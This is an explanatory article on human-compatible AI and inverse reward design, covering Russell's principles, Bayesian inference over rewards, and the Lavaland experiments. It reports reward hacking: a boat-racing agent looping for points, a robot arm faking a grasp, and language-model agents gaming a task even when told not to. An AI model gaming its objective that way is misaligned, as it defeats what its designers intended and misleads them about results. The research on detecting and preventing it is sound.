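# Human-compatible AI for robots: inverse reward design and learning objectives from human preferences

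## Stated objectives and what people want

Human-compatible AI is an approach to designing robots and other artificial agents in which the machine starts out uncertain about its objective and treats what people write, choose, demonstrate and correct as evidence of what they want. It is a reaction to the usual method, in which an engineer writes down a score and the robot maximizes it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, described the approach for general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Much of the technical work comes from researchers around the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which Russell and other academics founded there in 2016.

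### How a reward produces behaviour

Most of this work describes the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some *state* (where the robot stands, what it is carrying), the robot picks an *action*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over the steps available. A complete run of states and actions is a *trajectory*.

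*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "world model" for everything in this description except the reward. The split is useful because the best behaviour can be calculated only after someone has supplied a reward, and the mathematics doesn't determine where that reward should come from. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), the paper's lead author said he thought taking the objective as given had been a fine way to make progress, but that the assumption "has put blinders on the field".

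A reward has to cover more situations than anyone could list one by one, so many of the methods build it out of *features*, which are measured properties of a trajectory, such as the time a robot spends on grass. Each feature gets a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum:

$$r(\xi; w) = w^{\top}\phi(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Here $\xi$ is the trajectory, $\phi(\xi)$ the list of its feature values and $w$ the list of weights.

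Suppose a garden robot has to carry tools to a shed. Its designer gives it 20 points for arriving and subtracts 1 point for every second of travel, plus 2 more for every second on the lawn. The robot can take either of two routes.

| Route | Seconds in all | Seconds on grass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel path | 12 | 0 | 20 − 12 − 0 = 8 |
| Across the lawn | 7 | 5 | 20 − 7 − 10 = 3 |

The robot takes the gravel. If the designer had set the grass penalty at half a point per second, the lawn route would have scored 10.5 and the robot would have cut across. Its choice switches at exactly 1 point per second, because the short cut saves five seconds of travel but puts the robot on grass for five seconds. The penalty is the only part of the calculation that reflects the designer's concern for the grass, and she probably picked it by trying a few values and watching what the robot did.

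### Two ways for a written reward to fail

In spring the owner plants a flower bed on the straight line to the shed. A route through it takes five seconds, three of them over seedlings and none on grass. The written reward for this route is 20 − 5 = 15, the highest of any route, so the robot drives through the bed every time. If the owner would subtract 10 points for each second of damage, the trip is worth 15 − 30 = −15 to her.

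In the literature, the *proxy reward* is the function the robot actually has, and the *true reward* is the function that would express what the person wants, which the robot never sees. The true reward is an idealisation, since few people have a complete list of weights in mind, but it lets us describe the failure precisely, as the robot maximising the proxy reward perfectly while the true reward falls.

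The flower bed is an example of a *negative side effect*, in which the designer left something out and the robot damages it while doing its job. Leaving a feature out of a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which specifies that it does not matter. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that a system that learns by maximising reward is indifferent to whatever the reward omits, so a household robot asked to clean the house has no reason to protect the things in it. The standard illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food.

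*Reward hacking* is a different failure, in which the robot finds a way to raise the measure without delivering what the measure was supposed to track. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a vacuum cleaner, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If the robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. In a room with ten units of dirt, a robot that cleans the room once earns ten points, while each round of dumping and cleaning earns another ten. Rewarding a clean floor instead of the act of cleaning would close this loophole, although a robot could then do well by keeping people out of the room.

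That vacuum cleaner is a thought experiment, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a real agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average the agent scored 20 percent higher than human players.

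The targets in that game work as a shaping reward, meaning points given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to explain the risk that such points can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that each position the robot can be in has a fixed number, and the bonus for a move must equal the rise in that number, just as height gained on a hill depends only on where one starts and stops. A loop would then earn nothing because it ends where it began, but the boat earned points on every lap of the lagoon.

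Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* (2019) describes a case similar to the boat, in which a car in a racing game was told to optimise for speed and spun in a tight circle. Erdem Biyik, then a graduate student in the Stanford laboratory whose work the article covers, ran into the same problem with a robot arm. I-Connect007's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019), a reprint of the university's text, recounts that he wanted the arm to grasp a cylinder and hold it in the air. He wrote down three conditions: the hand must be closed, the object must be above a certain height, and the hand must be at that height too. The robot rolled the cylinder to the edge of the table, hit it upward and made a fist beside it in mid-air, so all three conditions held for a moment. The story illustrates the problem but does not measure it, since Biyik gave no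 figures and did not specify whether the arm was physical or simulated.

Where the line falls between the two failures is partly a matter of description. One could say that Biyik merely left out "the fingers must touch the cylinder". Still, the difference shows in whether the job gets done. The garden robot delivers the tools and ruins something else, whereas the boat never finishes the race. It also matters for the remedy, because a designer can guard against some side effects by telling the robot to disturb as little as possible, and that instruction would do little to stop a boat from collecting points in a lagoon. (*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives reward hacking a formal definition; the informal one is enough to follow the cases above.)

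### Why not write a better reward?

Each of these failures has a fix, and a more careful designer could have added the flower bed, the finishing line or the fingers to the objective. But designers tend to find these fixes only after the failure, and the list of things to add has no natural end. Dorsa Sadigh, who leads the Stanford laboratory, told Quanta Magazine that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will answer "collision avoidance". Yet a car designed only for that drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. She has been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

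Hadfield-Menell connects the difficulty to Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the objective. Test scores give some indication of how much pupils have learned, until the school starts teaching to the test. The same goes for any feature that merely correlates with what the designer cares about. The correlation is real before optimisation, but a strong optimiser searches out the behaviours where the measure and the goal diverge, as in the lagoon example.

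The problem persists in newer systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, cites the evaluation organisation METR as saying that reward hacking became increasingly evident in the models of early and mid 2025. It also reports that the rate of reward hacking on one task was 80% with the original prompt, 70% when the line "Please do not reward hack" was added, and 95% when the prompt asked for only those methods the task's designer had likely intended. These were language-model agents working on a computer, and one task is weak evidence about the effect of any particular sentence, but the results suggest that asking a system to follow the intent of a task is not a dependable substitute for getting the objective right.

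Even so, hand-written rewards remain hard to beat in robotics. *Better Reward Models for Robots* observes that a handcrafted reward takes a lot of labour but often works better than a general-purpose learned one. In *Eureka*, Ma (2023) reduced that labour by having a language model write reward code from a task description and then revise it based on training results. This speeds up the writing, but a description can leave out the flower bed as easily as a formula can. A written reward works best in a narrow setting that the designer has seen and tested, and relying on it becomes harder to justify as the robot meets situations she never considered.

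### Russell's three principles

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the classic version of the warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. He wrote that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also anticipated reward hacking. In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, he imagines a machine that learns to fight wars by playing a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

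Russell's contribution was to locate the fault in the definition of the field. In his account the "standard model" of AI counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives, and leaves it to people to put the right objectives in. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the book for a newsletter, points out how far the habit extends: control theory minimises a cost, statistics minimises a loss, and search looks for a stated goal. Russell wants to judge machines by whether their actions achieve *our* objectives. As Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues, people cannot necessarily put their values into words, so the technology has to respond to those values "whatever they are". He proposes three principles:

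1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It does not know at the start what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell intends these principles as guidance for the people who design machines, not as code. "Preferences" cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and "behaviour" includes any choice between options. The second principle does the most to prevent the failures described above. A robot that is sure of its written reward has no reason to hesitate at the flower bed, but one that treats the reward as a good guess may have reason to slow down, go round or ask.

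Critics have attacked the premise. David Leslie, reviewing the book in *Nature*, saw no intelligence in Russell's example of a robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that a machine with general intelligence would have the common sense to know better. The boat example is not evidence against their view, since nobody would credit the boat with common sense. The recent language models are harder to reconcile with that view, because they can understand an instruction about the designer's intentions well enough to discuss it and still game the task. This still does not show what a far more capable machine would do.

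Shah agrees that machines should pursue our objectives rather than their own, but the third principle requires a model of how preferences give rise to behaviour, and he thinks such a model is extremely hard to get completely right. A robot that is uncertain and lets people correct it might still work despite errors in the model, but he is not convinced that this is enough.

In a footnote, *Inverse Reward Design* defines "robot" as any artificial agent, and much of the related literature uses the word the same way. Many of the robots in this literature are squares moving on a grid or players in a mathematical game. Results from physical machines are labeled as such below, and a "robot" without that label may well be software.

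### Learning from people who make mistakes

To act on the second and third principles a robot needs a way to turn behaviour into beliefs about rewards. The usual tool is Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a set of candidate rewards and a *prior*, which is a probability for each. It then observes some evidence $e$, say a route the owner walked, and updates:

$$P(r \mid e) \;\propto\; P(e \mid r)\,P(r)$$

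The new probability of a candidate reward $r$ is proportional to its old probability times the chance that the person would have behaved this way if $r$ were what she wanted. These new probabilities, which add up to one, are called the *posterior*.

The factor $P(e \mid r)$ requires a model of the person. Assuming that she always picks the best option is too brittle, because a single slip would rule out the correct reward for good. Most of the work instead assumes *noisily rational choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality after a formula in statistical physics. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors cite versions of it in earlier papers by Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008). The chance that the person chooses trajectory $\xi$ is

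$$P(\xi \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi)\big)}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi')\big)}$$

where the sum runs over all the options open to her. The parameter $\beta$ expresses how reliably she picks what is best for her. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes ever closer to choosing the best option every time. Only differences in reward count. The odds between two options are $\exp(\beta \times \text{difference})$, so near-ties come out close to a coin flip and expensive mistakes are rare. Doubling every weight in the reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, which means that a number for $\beta$ has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward.

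Suppose that in the garden example, before the flower bed was added, the robot does not know whether the owner minds about the lawn. It gives equal probability to a penalty of 2 points per second on grass and to no penalty. The gravel route scores 8 points either way, while the lawn route scores 3 with the penalty and 13 without it. The robot then sees the owner walk to the shed along the gravel. With $\beta = 0.2$, an owner who minds would do so 73% of the time and an owner who does not mind 27%, so the robot's belief that she minds rises from 50% to 73%. A second walk along the gravel raises it to 88%.

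With $\beta = 1$, a single walk would have taken the belief to 99.3%. This lets the robot learn quickly if the owner really is that consistent. But if she kept to the gravel that morning because she was on the telephone and not paying attention, the robot has become almost certain because of an accident. In the 2018 interview, Hadfield-Menell said that assuming people are more rational lets a robot learn more from what they do, but assuming too much rationality can lead to quite bad behaviour, so he would rather err somewhat on the low side.

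The prior also limits what a robot can learn. If a candidate objective starts with zero probability, its probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. If neither of the garden robot's candidates mentions flower beds, it can watch the owner step round the seedlings all summer without learning that the owner cares about them. Russell proposes that a machine give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation. In practice, designers use a short list of features and hope it covers what matters.

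The same two formulas apply to many kinds of evidence, but the options differ. In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, the options are the trajectories the person could have followed. When a robot shows her two clips and asks which she prefers, the clips are the options. In an assistance game, the person also knows that the robot is learning from her actions and can choose them accordingly. In inverse reward design, the options are the reward functions a designer could have written, and the robot interprets the one she wrote as another piece of behaviour.

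## Inverse reward design: a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, opens with an engineer called Alice who programs a mobile robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a vision system to recognise those and writes a reward for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes to a patch of lava. The vision system has never seen lava, so its output there is meaningless. The reward computed from that output could be anything, and the robot may drive straight in.

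Alice could add a penalty for lava if she thought of it. Inverse reward design (IRD) addresses what she does not think of by changing how the robot interprets the reward she wrote. She tested that reward on maps of grass and dirt, where a huge penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's driving. Her choice is therefore good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava. A robot that accounts for this will be fairly sure about grass and uncertain about lava. This is much more useful than being unsure of everything, which would make the robot hesitate on grass too.

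### The design problem and its inverse

The starting point is the *reward design problem*, which Singh, Lewis and Barto formalised in 2010. It has four parts:

$$P = \langle r^*,\ \tilde M,\ \tilde{\mathcal R},\ \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)\rangle$$

- $r^*$ is the true reward.
- $\tilde M$ is a world model of the place where the designer expects the robot to work. In Alice's case this is a map of grass and dirt.
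- $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ is the set of proxy rewards she could write.
- $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)$ is an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory if the robot receives the proxy $\tilde r$ in $\tilde M$.

The designer has to pick a proxy from $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ that makes the robot's behaviour in $\tilde M$ score well under $r^*$. The proxy does not have to resemble $r^*$.

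Singh and his co-authors considered limited agents. A robot that cannot plan very far ahead may do better with a reward that differs from the true one, for instance one that also rewards intermediate steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider a limited designer, whose proxy reward differs from the true reward because people make mistakes.

Researchers still use the forward problem. *RDA* (2026), which concerns an automated agent that writes rewards, replaces the true reward with a text or video instruction. It defines the problem as finding the reward whose trained policy scores highest for matching that instruction.

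In the *inverse* problem, the robot has to infer the true reward $r^*$ from a set $\mathcal R$ of candidates. It knows which proxy $\tilde r$ the designer, Alice, wrote, which proxies she could have written, which world she was writing for and how a robot would respond to each proxy there. The method only makes sense because the environment Alice had in mind can differ from the one the robot is now in. If they were always the same, the robot could safely optimise any proxy that had worked.

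### From one assumption to a posterior

IRD rests on a single assumption about designers, which is that a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. Write $\tilde w$ for the proxy's weights and $w^*$ for the true ones. The assumption then becomes a version of noisily rational choice:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb E\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,\big]\Big)$$

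This is easiest to read from the inside out. A robot given the proxy $\tilde w$ acts on the training map and produces trajectories $\xi$. We score those trajectories with the true weights and average the scores, because the designer may expect the robot to be slightly erratic. The higher the average, the more likely she is to write $\tilde w$. As before, $\beta$ measures how good she is at choosing.

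The proxy's weights affect the formula only through the behaviour they produce. Two proxies that lead to the same driving on the training map are therefore equally likely, however much their weights differ. The formula does not include the map on which the robot will later work.

Since the reward is a weighted sum, the true weights can come outside the average. What remains inside is a list of average feature totals, such as seconds of travel and seconds on grass, which we can call $\tilde\phi$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for any candidate $w$:

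$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\;P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_{w'}\big)\,dw'$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior. The numerator measures how good the behaviour Alice obtained would be if $w$ were what she wanted. The integral in $\tilde Z(w)$ runs over every proxy $w'$ she could have written and measures how well she could have done with the alternatives. The term $\phi_{w'}$ is the feature totals that $w'$ would have produced. A candidate $w$ gains probability when Alice's proxy compares well with those alternatives.

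Without the denominator, the inference would fail. A candidate that gave every trajectory 100 points would give Alice's choice a high score and so appear more probable than every sensible candidate. With $\tilde Z(w)$ in place, the extra 100 points multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features of every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged.

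### The posterior on lava

As a small example, suppose Alice's training map has the garden robot's two routes, with the same times and points but with dirt in place of gravel. Alice can write only two proxies, one with a penalty of 2 points per second on grass and one without, and the robot always takes the route with the higher score. She writes the one with the penalty, and the robot takes the dirt route. The robot then infers whether she really minds about grass, using $\beta = 0.2$.

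| True grass penalty | Dirt route worth | Grass route worth | Numerator | $\tilde Z$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per second | 8 | 3 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 0.73 |
| none | 8 | 13 | 4.95 | 18.42 | 0.27 |

The dirt route is worth 8 points to Alice whether or not she minds about the grass, so the numerators are equal and only the difference in the denominators changes the robot's belief. If she didn't mind, she could have gotten 13 points by leaving the penalty out, so she would have been less likely to write it. The robot's belief that she minds therefore rises from 50% to 73%. The garden robot reached the same figure after seeing its owner walk along the gravel, because in this model writing a reward that leads to a route is equally strong evidence as taking the route.

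We can also add a weight for each second spent in lava, with candidate values of −10, 0 and +10. Neither route on the training map touches lava, so the lava weight multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. For a designer who minds about grass, the ratio stays at 0.73 under all three candidates, which means they make her proxy equally likely. The robot's posterior over the lava weight is therefore the same as its prior. If it began 80% sure that lava is bad, it remains 80% sure.

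A robot that takes the proxy literally would give lava a weight of zero, because Alice left lava out. The IRD robot treats zero as one of three candidate weights. On a new map with a route that spends two seconds in lava, the candidates give the route values that differ by up to 40 points, and a planner can treat that difference as a warning. However, the +10 candidate also remains, because nothing in Alice's reward can rule out that lava is highly desirable.

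### When leaving something out is informative

IRD closely resembles inference in *pragmatics*, the study of how people understand more than the literal meaning of words. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are. The sentence does not imply this, but a speaker who meant "all" would have said "all". Recent models of this inference, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite, start with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. A speaker chooses her words for their effect on that listener, and the real listener infers from them what she meant. In IRD the designer is the speaker, a robot that simply optimises the proxy is the literal listener, and the IRD robot is the real listener, which infers what the designer meant by the proxy.

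The apples example also helps explain why Alice's silence about lava is uninformative. We can infer something when a speaker leaves out "all" because including it would have changed what the listener understood. A lava penalty would have changed nothing on a map without lava, so we can't infer anything from its absence.

An omission is stronger evidence if the omitted thing was present during testing. Suppose the garden's flower bed already lay on the short route when the designer tested her reward. She wrote no penalty for damaging it, so the robot drove through the seedlings. That trip was worth −15 to her if she minds the damage and 15 if she doesn't. A penalty would have made the robot take the gravel, for 8 points. With the same $\beta$, a designer who minds would leave the penalty out about 1% of the time, and one who doesn't mind would leave it out about 80% of the time. The robot's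 belief that she minds therefore drops from 50% to roughly 1%.

That is a sensible conclusion if she stood there and watched. But if she tested in winter, when the bed was bare soil, and the robot's record of the test map shows a flower bed, the robot becomes almost certain of something false. IRD needs a correct description of what the designer saw when she wrote the reward. That description is easy to supply in a simulator, but an engineer who has been adjusting a physical machine for months may not have kept one.

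### Why the denominator is expensive

In the example, $\tilde Z$ had two terms. In general, it is an integral over every proxy the designer could have written. To get the feature totals for each proxy, the robot must work out the best behaviour under that proxy on the training map. With six features and only ten possible values for each weight, it would have to solve a million of these planning problems.

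The normalizing constant $\tilde Z(w)$ varies with the candidate $w$, so it doesn't cancel when two candidates are compared, as the shared constant in many Bayesian calculations does. Statisticians call such a problem *doubly intractable*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two ways around it.

**Sampling proxies.** Pick a limited number $N$ of weight vectors at random, solve the planning problem for each, and replace the integral by a sum:

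$$\hat Z(w) = \exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_w\big) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_i\big)$$

The sum covers the sampled proxies, and $\phi_i$ holds the feature totals for proxy $i$. The extra term at the front stands for a designer who writes the candidate $w$ itself as her proxy. The authors included it because it helped in practice. A likely reason is that $\phi_w$ comes from the best behaviour available under $w$, and a small random sample could easily miss behaviour that good. The denominator would then be too small and the candidate would look more plausible than it is. (Printed versions of the formula differ in this first term. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give it without $\beta$ in the conference proceedings, and one copy online lacks the exponential. The form above agrees with the definition of $\tilde Z$.)

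**Imagined demonstrations.** The other approach replaces the proxies Alice could have written with the trajectories the robot could have followed:

$$Z(w) = \Big(\int \exp\big(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\Big)^{\beta}, \qquad \hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \left[\frac{\exp\big(w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\int \exp\big(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi}\right]^{\beta} P(w)$$

The bracketed term is the probability that a noisily rational person whose reward is $w$ would produce a trajectory with the feature totals $\tilde\phi$. Raising it to the power $\beta$ has the same effect as seeing her do so $\beta$ times. The robot therefore solves the training map with Alice's proxy, treats the resulting behaviour as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method for learning from demonstrations. The robot uses a larger $\beta$ when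 it trusts Alice more as a designer.

In the two-route example, this shortcut also gives exactly 73%. On larger maps the two approaches can give different results, because the integral over trajectories includes pointless wandering that no proxy would produce. The shortcut is useful because the robot has to plan with only one proxy, Alice's, to get $\tilde\phi$.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid called Lavaland, where a robot moves one cell at a time in four directions. The true reward is higher when the robot reaches a target quickly, stays off the grass and avoids lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They ran four conditions that differ in what the robot can measure.

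| Condition | What the proxy reward works on | What happens at the lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A yes-or-no feature for each of the four terrains | The lava feature appears for the first time |
| Disagreeing sensors | Two sensors, each with features for grass, dirt and target | It looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 measurements per cell, with weights fitted to samples of grass, dirt and target | The measurements follow an unfamiliar pattern and their score is arbitrary |
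| Classifier | The same measurements, first sorted into grass, dirt or target | The classifier has no correct label to give it |

The side-effect condition is the worked example on a bigger map. The two-sensor condition models reward hacking, with the sensors standing for points and winning in the boat race. During training the sensors always give the same reading, so only the sum of their weights affects behaviour. If Alice gives 10 points for a target on sensor A and none on sensor B, then 5 and 5 would have produced the same driving, and so would 0 and 10. The posterior therefore determines the sum but not how it is divided between the sensors. A real target, which both sensors detect, is worth 10 points under all of these candidates, while a lava cell that only one sensor registers as a target could be worth 10 or nothing.

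The last two conditions are meant to be more realistic, since a designer who forgot about lava is unlikely to have built a lava detector. In these conditions, the robot doesn't observe the terrain type directly, but receives measurements whose distribution depends on it. The intended proxy rewards are +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For the raw-observation condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples drawn from these three terrains.

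"Inverse Reward Design" compared a robot that optimises the proxy literally with robots that use IRD, one for each approximation of the denominator, and counted the share of runs that entered lava. The IRD robots planned for the worst of the rewards they still considered plausible. They entered lava less often than the literal robot in both of the simple conditions, so the same method helped against both side effects and reward hacking. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, even though the robot had no feature for lava. The paper shows the shares in a bar chart without giving the numbers, on an axis that runs to 40% for the two simple conditions and to 80% for the two harder ones.

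The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The literal robot does badly because a single misclassified cell is enough to attract it. Suppose a map has five lava cells and the classifier independently mistakes each one for a target with a probability of 20%. The chance of at least one false target is then 67%, and a robot that earns its points at targets will head for it. IRD also struggles because it searches for a reward that is a weighted sum of the raw measurements, while the behaviour it has to explain came from a reward on labels, and sorting measurements into labels is not linear. The inference has to find weights that imitate the classifier tolerably well and then work out how uncertain those weights are. The first step is easy when the proxy is already linear in the measurements.

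These results show that the mechanism can work, but several choices favoured it. Only entering lava counted against a robot, so one that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly. The only comparison was with the fully literal robot, and a simple rule of avoiding anything unfamiliar might have done as well. The researchers also chose the details of the cautious planner after comparing options internally on the features of the two simple conditions, so its success there is a little less surprising. Nobody played the role of Alice, since the program picked the proxy at random in the simple conditions and the researchers fixed it by hand in the others.

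### What later work has done about the limits

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that they cover only linear rewards, and that IRD can't be expected to perform well unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. They give the example of a Lavaland that represents each terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of the three colours can favour redder cells but cannot mark one particular mixture as dangerous, so no candidate reward would be close to the true one.

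*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) loosened the first restriction. The inference depends only on the behaviour a proxy produces, so the proxies and the candidate true rewards can have different forms. The designer can write simple weighted sums while the candidates include more complicated rewards. In simulations where the designer answered a series of questions about linear rewards, the answers were enough to recover a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features, although the set of candidates still had to contain something close to that reward.

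A designer may also notice the flower bed later and add a feature for it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot measure the new feature in the behaviour produced by each proxy it has already received, then recompute the posterior with the extra weight included. This preserves the earlier evidence, but somebody still has to notice that the feature is missing.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the robot against the worst of all the reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy in the situations an existing policy visits. This requires no feature list. The correlation doesn't limit the true reward in situations that policy never visits, just as Alice's training map of grass and dirt doesn't limit the reward for lava. Their guarantee holds only if the true reward has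 that correlation with the proxy. They offer a linear version too, so that people can see from its weights which feature would cause the trouble. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also uses linear rewards, and gives a procedure for choosing their terms and narrowing down the weights by asking for preferences.

Progress on modeling the designer's mistakes has been slower. IRD treats errors as independent, but people tend to repeat their mistakes. A designer who always overrates speed will overrate it in every reward she writes, and a robot that counts each reward as fresh evidence will become confident that her bias reflects what she wants. He and Dragan update separately on every revision of a reward, which assumes that each revision is independent of the earlier ones. In practice, engineers usually revise a reward by adjusting the last version. In the two-route example,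 one proxy raised the robot's confidence to 73%, and a second would raise it to 88% even if Alice had just copied the first.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies how to combine two sources of evidence about a reward when they conflict because the model behind at least one of them is wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods, as Bayes' rule prescribes, can produce misplaced confidence in a compromise between the two. The paper's algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, instead falls back on a broader distribution over rewards. In a toy environment, every method compared had to trade caution against usefulness. The algorithm also responds only to visible conflict, so it would miss a bias shared by both rewards, since they would agree.

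Planning is still the bottleneck in the inference. Mindermann and colleagues solve the planning problems once, in advance, and reuse the stored trajectories for every candidate reward. This works because a proxy's behaviour on the training map does not depend on what the designer truly wants. He and Dragan keep a limited sample of candidate rewards, but their method also chooses new environments to show the designer, so it has to plan for every sampled reward in every candidate environment. They made this fast enough for a simplified driving simulator by solving many problems at once. They note that replacing each planning problem with a full reinforcement-learning run would be intractable if done naively, and they leave a better way as an open question. This matters for current robots because most of their skills come from training rather than from a quick planner.

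### Rewards written by real people

The original experiments had no human participants. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) included them a year later in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, with the slightly different aim of making rewards easier to write. Writing one reward that works on several maps is tedious because a change that fixes one map tends to break another. The researchers let people write a separate reward for each map and used the IRD model to combine them, multiplying the likelihoods as if each reward were independent evidence about the same true reward.

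Thirty people recruited online wrote a separate reward for each of five grid maps, and another sixty did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone also used the usual method of writing a single reward for all the environments. The researchers scored the results by *regret*, the amount of true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in environments the participants had not seen. Averaged over both tasks, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret.

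The most telling comparison for IRD itself is a smaller one within the grid study. The researchers took the single rewards that people had written for all five maps and compared using them literally with using them as evidence. Treating them as evidence lowered the regret, which directly supports IRD's central idea with rewards that people wrote, although separate rewards still did better. The robot planned with the average of its posterior, which ignores uncertainty, so the gain came from the inference, not from caution.

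The follow-up studies also found that a written reward is most informative when few other rewards would have produced the same behaviour. When many rewards lead to the right route on a map, the designer's task is easy, but her choice reveals little about the true reward. A map without lava is the extreme case, since any lava weight would produce the same route. The advantage of writing separate rewards was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. It disappeared when every map contained all five, because the designer then had to get every trade-off right in each reward.

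These results might look better than they would in ordinary use because the participants did not have to decide what they wanted. The researchers showed them the correct trajectory and asked for a reward that would reproduce it. This made it possible to calculate regret, but it removed a good part of the difficulty of reward design.

He and Dragan's study was closer to real practice. They asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards that would make a simulated car change lanes the way each expert preferred. Each expert revised the reward over four rounds. Between rounds, the computer presented a new traffic situation, picked at random, by how crowded the road was, or by how much the expert's answer should reveal about the true reward. The true rewards were unknown, so the researchers counted faults such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards led to the fewest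 faults in new situations when the computer had picked situations by how much they should reveal. Those situations were often not the crowded ones, and in one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

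## Acting on an uncertain reward: caution and questions

The IRD posterior shows which parts of a written reward are well supported, but the robot still needs a rule for acting on it. The standard rule is to maximise expected reward. With a weighted sum, that rule makes no use of the uncertainty, because the average over candidates can be taken on the weights alone:

$$\mathbb E_w\big[w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big] = \big(\mathbb E_w[w]\big)^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

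The left side is a trajectory's reward averaged over every candidate set of weights, and the right side is its reward under the average weights. Two robots with the same average weights will therefore take the same route, even if one is nearly certain of the reward and the other is very unsure. Uncertainty affects the choice only if the robot is averse to risk or can learn more before it acts.

Suppose Alice's robot can reach the target on its new map in four steps, one of them across a lava cell, or in eight steps by a detour over dirt. Each step subtracts 1 point from the reward. The lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10.

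| Lava weight | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst | −14 | −8 |

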